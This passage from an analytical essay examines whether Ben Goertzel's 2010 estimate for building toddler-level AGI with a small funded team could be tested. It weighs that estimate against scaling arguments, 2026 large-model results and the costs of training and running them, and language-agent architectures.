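Eighteen calendar years have passed, which is six times the lower end of his range but less than twice the upper end. If his estimate was too short by a factor of ten, the lower end would fall in 2038 and the upper end in 2108. However, the estimate counts only years in which the project has adequate money. He had said that $1.5 million a year might be enough to run at full speed. If a third of the 2017 token money went to the design, it would have paid for eight years at that rate, which is still within the original range. If hardly any of it did, very little of the time that has passed counts toward the estimate.

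So under his own rule, he has no reason to stop, and he may never have one unless he says which end of the range he means and how much money is needed before the period begins.

An estimate that depends on funding can still be refuted. The 2010 version specified the team's makeup, the cost, what the team would build, and a maximum of eight years to build it. Anyone with $40 million could have tested it, but nobody did.

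If nobody fixes the amount in advance, a project can blame any missed date on lack of money. The condition in 2020 was "reasonable funding", which can always be interpreted later as more than the project received. An organisation that raises the money can also say afterwards that too little of it reached the research. Such complaints might be true, but a funder who accepts all of them cannot learn that the design was wrong.

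### A test that could settle it

One of the people surveyed at AGI-09 proposed a funding plan that would also work as a test. In a blog post with the same title as the survey article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), he guessed that the right people could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million. Because a government couldn't know who the right people were, he suggested spending $2 billion to $4 billion over the decade. Several teams would start with $10 million to $30 million each, and the funder would then move money towards those with the best results. Goertzel's $25 million is within the range for that first round.

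To test whether money was the obstacle, the funder would have to give teams different amounts. One team could build CogPrime with the full $25 million and 33 people, and a second could build it with the $10 million that Goertzel thought might be enough in a cheaper country. A third could spend $25 million on a rival design with the same target. The three projects would cost $60 million in total, slightly more than SingularityNET put towards its supercomputer and data centres. The two CogPrime teams would compete for the same few experienced programmers, so the funder would have to divide those programmers fairly between the teams.

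Before any payment, the funder and the teams would sign a description of the toddler, a set of tests written by outsiders, and a list of the results that would count as failure. Auditors would publish how much money reached the research. A team would have to report any problem it saw, such as a late payment or a bad manager, within a month, while somebody could still fix it.

The first payment would cover one year and a trial of PLN and MOSES, each with and without the other. A clear failure in that trial would end the CogPrime projects at a cost of a few million dollars. By the third year, each team still funded would have to run its complete prototype in an unfamiliar virtual preschool. Tests of the toddler itself would come in the fifth year, and only teams that had passed every earlier test would get extra money, up to the eighth year.

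If the larger CogPrime team built a system with a toddler's abilities and the smaller one got stuck for lack of staff, that would strongly support Goertzel's explanation. If both got stuck at the same place, lack of money was not the problem. A single pair of teams might differ through luck, which is a reason to repeat the comparison with several designs.

The test would have been easier to interpret in 2010. A team starting now would want to use large language models, which Goertzel considers a valuable component. If that team built an AI with a toddler's abilities in five years, nobody could be sure that 33 people would have done the same by 2015 without such models.

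## Whether large trained models have overtaken the estimates

The laboratories behind today's large language models trained networks to predict text, without first planning a whole mind. They improved the networks mainly by adding computing power and data, a strategy researchers call scaling. If scaling leads to general intelligence, nobody would have much reason to act on the architecture builders' estimates, even if they were all correct.

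### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scaling is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that the most effective methods, by a large margin, were general ones that can use ever more computing power.

Sutton's explanation starts from the falling price of computing. During a typical project, researchers act as if their computing power were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the task. Sutton says this always helps at first. A few years later computers are far more powerful, but the added knowledge has often made the program too complicated to take advantage of them.

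Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton therefore wanted researchers to build in only methods for searching and learning, and to let the system discover the rest.

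Cyc, with its thirty million hand-written assertions, is a clear case of what Sutton warned against. CogPrime is harder to classify. Its MOSES component is a search method, and the system would learn most of its knowledge. But Goertzel divided memory into six kinds and chose a process for each, partly by analogy with human psychology, and Sutton distrusted "building in how we think we think". Sutton's four examples don't show whether that kind of structure is a mistake. They concern single tasks with clear scores, and most of the losing programs contained knowledge about the task, whereas Goertzel was specifying ways to acquire and use knowledge.

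Shapira asked whether the last decade had proved Sutton right, and Goertzel said no. He agreed that general intelligence needs a lot of computing power, but said most researchers already knew that. He rejected the claim that scale is all it needs, which goes further than Sutton's essay, where people still have to find methods that improve with scale. As evidence that scale is not enough, he cited about 600,000 lines of code accidentally released from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He called the code "neural-symbolic hackery", meaning that Anthropic's engineers had surrounded the trained network with a lot of ordinary programming.

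### From a dead end to 20%

Goertzel had been much more dismissive of large models in 2020, after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In *GPT3 -- Super-Cool but Not a Path to AGI* (2020), he called it a dead end for AGI. His main complaint was that it lacked "symbol grounding", the ability to connect an abstract idea with particular cases. For instance, GPT-3 could write a correct line of code for reversing any list, but made mistakes when reversing a list of eight numbers itself. People normally learn what reversing a list means before they learn to program it.

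He found the same weakness in its arithmetic. GPT-3 was reliable with two-digit numbers but right only about 20% of the time with four or five digits. A person who knows the method gets nearly all such sums right, and one who doesn't gets nearly all of them wrong. A score of 20% suggested that GPT-3 was filling in between examples it had seen. Goertzel also pointed out that scores on language tasks had risen in a straight line while the number of parameters grew exponentially, roughly

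score = *a* + *b* × log(number of parameters)

so each tenfold increase in size bought the same number of points. He thought no one could afford to reach general intelligence that way.

These were fair observations about GPT-3, but Goertzel used them to predict what its successors could become. He wrote that AGI would need to understand what its own code does in specific cases and to do mathematics far beyond its examples. He thought the viable paths lay "in wholly different directions". Later systems acquired much of both abilities while still using a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-3, at their core. Goertzel can reply that many of them also use separate programs to run code and check proofs. He noted in 2020 that successful mathematical systems represent mathematical structures explicitly.

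By early 2024 Goertzel's opinion of transformers had risen. He told Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that they might make up 20% of an eventual AGI architecture, "not 90% but also not 1%". They could supply knowledge and help direct the system's attention, as ECAN does in CogPrime. He still wanted logic for long chains of reasoning and evolutionary programs for creativity. He also admitted that he hadn't quite foreseen how much of the economy a system could affect before reaching AGI. He now thought such systems might make 80% to 95% of jobs obsolete.

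In Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, a 2025 interview, Goertzel said most AGI researchers expected a language model to be combined with other components, but disagreed about whether it would be 80% or 20% of the whole. He did not say what the percentages measured. If they mean shares of the work, and a team can get the language model's share free by using somebody else's model, a 20% share would cut his 2010 plan from 165 person-years to 132 and its labour cost from about $21 million to $17 million. An 80% share would leave 33 person-years, or $4.3 million.

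Large models also change the cost of whatever work is left. Goertzel said in the same interview that he had produced about ten small test programs before breakfast by describing them to a model, where each would once have taken him half a day. He put the gain at 20 to 50 times. Suppose half of the 165 person-years is work that now goes 20 times faster:

82.5 + (82.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 87 person-years

The total falls by almost half. It would not fall much further even if programming took no time, because most of the remaining work is not programming. Small prototypes are probably the easiest work to speed up, so the real saving could be smaller. Either way, a team can no longer use a person-year estimate from 2010 to work out how many people it would need to hire.

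### What large models could do by late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, which runs annual general AI conferences, an unreleased model generated the proof. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, then helped to formalise and check it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra had also helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

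Astra could also do longer computer tasks with little supervision. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's claim that, given a goal, Astra can build a website, research a topic online, or install and troubleshoot software largely on its own. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

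In spring 2026, Goertzel had written in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that progress from scaling had flattened, with ten times the training compute now giving only about twice the improvement on benchmarks. Astra's results don't refute this, because laboratories also improve their training methods and the software around the model. For the same reason, slower progress from scaling alone would be weak evidence of how soon the laboratories' complete systems will reach a given level.

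None of these systems followed the developmental path that several builders had planned. OpenCog's roadmap put toddler-level AI well before an artificial scientist, but large models were working on research mathematics before anyone had shown that they had all the common sense of a small child. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh said of Astra that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old could do and the model could not.

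### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived."

Huang had a financial interest in claiming that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang's post advertised 400,000 more chips to come. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns.

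The following week the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed. It noted that neither man had given a definition or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Its list includes Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, a test in which a robot takes a university course, and an employment test. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had suggested ten very different tasks, and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

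The society found evidence for several of the proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others. The society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's game. It also declined to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which the stronger, unreleased model had generated. A company's systems can together have every ability on a list without any one system combining them. These distinctions are reasonable, though the society isn't a neutral judge either, since Goertzel leads it and is developing a rival approach.

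Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate work with many steps. The second score matters more under OpenAI's Charter definition of general AI, which, as quoted in Business Standard, requires a system to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But the score doesn't measure the percentage of jobs Astra can do, so it doesn't refute Brockman's claim.

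The builders' targets also differ. Voss wants a system that runs on one ordinary computer and keeps learning as a new employee would, and Goertzel's 2010 target was a toddler-like system in a virtual or physical preschool. Even if everyone accepted Brockman's claim, someone would still have to test Astra against each of those targets.

### What the money comparison shows

In November 2026 The Next Web reported, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter:

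$10.9 billion ÷ $25 million = 436

At that rate OpenAI lost the whole of Goertzel's 2010 budget about every five hours. But the loss doesn't measure the cost of building a model, since another $10.9 billion from customers would have erased it without making any model cheaper to build. OpenAI took in $10 billion and spent nearly $21 billion, which had to cover answering users' requests, paying staff, selling the product and running experiments on several models.

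Cost estimates for single training runs are closer to what the builders were trying to price. The table uses figures from the cloud-computing company Lambda, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's own report on its V3 model, and Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2024.

| What the figure covers | Cost | Multiple of $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, one run at rented prices (Lambda) | $4.6 million | 0.2 |
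| DeepSeek-V3, final run | $5.6 million | 0.2 |
| GPT-4, computing for training (Stanford) | $78 million | 3 |
| Google's Gemini Ultra, computing for training (Stanford) | $191 million | 8 |
| OpenAI, adjusted operating loss for one quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | 436 |

These runs look cheap because their cost figures leave out most of the development. DeepSeek stated that its figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and none of the estimates includes the salaries of everyone who worked on the model. Goertzel's $25 million was meant to pay for a team for five years, though it also excluded the fourteen years he had already spent on the design.

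OpenAI has published no price for Astra. If it used 100,000 chips for 90 days at $3 per chip-hour, both invented figures, the run would cost $648 million. That is 26 times Goertzel's budget, still far below 436 times.

It is hard to say which approach gives more intelligence per dollar, because nobody has spent even $25 million on CogPrime under the conditions Goertzel set. Spending on language models grew partly because developers could show funders a small model, then a larger one that did more, and plot performance against size. By Lambda's estimate, the computing for one of the most persuasive of these demonstrations cost less than a fifth of Goertzel's budget. CogPrime had no comparable demonstration, because Goertzel expected the main benefit only once all the parts worked together.

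The demonstration he had hoped for since 2010, his "AGI Sputnik", happened, but with a method he considered inadequate. He told Koetsier that since ChatGPT, teams working on other kinds of AI had found it far easier to raise money.

### Language agents as architectures

Builders also reply that the laboratories no longer rely on language models alone. A language agent is a program that puts a model in a loop with stored information and tools, so that it can act, observe the result and act again. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents CoALA, a framework for describing such agents that draws on Soar and related architectures.

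They start from a similarity between language models and the rules in older architectures. A production rule says that if the system finds *X*, it may produce *Y*. A language model takes a text *X* and adds a continuation *Y*, choosing among many possible continuations with probability

P(*Y* | *X*)

On this view, the model is like an enormous set of production rules that nobody had to write, each with a probability attached. Sumers and colleagues think this removes two of the old architectures' main handicaps, the need to specify many rules in advance and the restriction to what logic could express. The drawback is that nobody can read the rules, which lie in billions of parameters.

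Soar needs a procedure for deciding which rule to use and what to do with the result, and CoALA gives agents a similar one. For example, an agent repairing a program holds the request and the latest error message in working memory. It can retrieve notes on an earlier repair from long-term memory, reason about the cause of the error, and write down what it has learned, which are all internal actions. Editing the code and running the tests are external actions. The agent plans, acts, puts the test results into working memory and starts again.

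Later work finds the same correspondence. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) compares agents with the Common Model of Cognition, a specification of the components a mind needs. Long-term memory corresponds to the agent's memory, perception and movement to its tools, goal selection to its planning, and the rule cycle to the code that controls the loop. *From Language to Action* (2026) investigates whether language models can serve as the core of a robot's cognitive architecture, surrounded by episodic and working memory. Goertzel said in 2025 that the leading products were already "multi-part cognitive architectures" behind a single interface.

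Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a trained network can affect its performance. The benchmark puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard procedure, which removes the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with software that let the same trained network keep its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

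This supports the builders' view that a mind needs memory as well as a good predictor. It gives less support to elaborate designs, because the memory that made the difference was a record of the model's own reasoning, and the model needed no logic engine, internal economy or separate store for each kind of knowledge.

Some resemblances between agents and older architectures are also superficial. Soar can automatically turn the solution of a problem into a new rule, a process called chunking. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that CoALA has no formal counterpart to this process. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for distinguishing facts from experiences without specifying different ways of storing them. For example, a technical fact should last until better evidence replaces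 it, while the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it leads to a lasting change in behaviour.

Goertzel objects that developers freeze a model's parameters after training. Notes in an external memory can give the model information from earlier, but the network itself doesn't learn from the experience as a brain does. Ordinary training on new material can make a network lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and he doubts that larger models will solve it. He also thinks companies neglect creativity because they can automate much of the economy without it.

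His list of what AGI needs includes reasoning machinery that can combine simple steps in new ways and inspect its intermediate results. A reader commented under his 2026 post that Claude Code already does this by writing its reasoning as a program, running it, looking at the result and revising it. The reader added that people have no reasoning engine in their heads either and have to work on paper in much the same way. If that is right, a general model with a few ordinary tools can do some of what CogPrime uses specialised components to do.

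Whether language agents count as integrated architectures therefore depends on how much of the integration people have to design. Engineers write the loop, the memory and the connections to tools, and 600,000 lines is a lot of engineering. But what the agent retrieves, which tool it uses and how it interprets the result depend largely on what the model learned in training. Sutton could accept such a system without giving up his main point. Builders can fairly say that useful agents have several cooperating parts, but those agents don't use PLN, MOSES or Voss's network of concepts, so their success isn't evidence for any of the three.

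### A right date and an unsupported plan

In his 2026 post, Goertzel wrote that human-level AGI could emerge in 12 to 18 months, though it could easily take 36 to 48. The post was an appeal for researchers, managers and investors to join his new organisation, OpenBGI. If one of the large laboratories builds a system in 2028 that everyone accepts as AGI, his forecast would look good, as would the 2029 date he shares with Kurzweil. But that system would be no evidence for or against his claim that 33 people could have built an AI with a toddler's abilities for $25 million.

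Bayes's theorem shows why. Suppose a funder gives that claim a 10% chance of being true, and thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build AGI by 2029 whether or not it is true. When AGI arrives,

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.10

and the funder should still give the claim 10%. The date would count in its favour only if AGI by 2029 were more likely in a world where the small project could have succeeded. If the chance were 66% in that world and 60% otherwise, the 10% would rise only to about 11%. Goertzel told Shapira that either scaling or the integration of many mechanisms would fit Kurzweil's forecast, which is a good reason not to treat the date as evidence for one of them.

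How the laboratory's system worked would be more informative. If it needed separate processes for logic, learning and attention that helped one another when one got stuck, that would support cognitive synergy. It wouldn't support the $25 million price, because the laboratory would have spent far more.

Goertzel's colleagues are developing OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with components of Hyperon. If it reached human level, people could reasonably credit the design, the language model or both. The team could test this by running the same model with ordinary notes and tools in place of the Hyperon components, on the same tasks and with the same computing time. A large advantage for OmegaClaw would be the best evidence so far that the design matters. Even then, the small team's expenses would not be the full cost of the system, because another organisation would have paid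 to train the model.

If scaling produced AGI, CogPrime might still have been a workable design. Goertzel compares minds to flying machines, which include aeroplanes, helicopters and blimps, and there may also be several ways to build a mind. But funders would need another reason to pay for CogPrime, such as lower running costs or reasoning that people can inspect, and the 2010 estimates cover neither.
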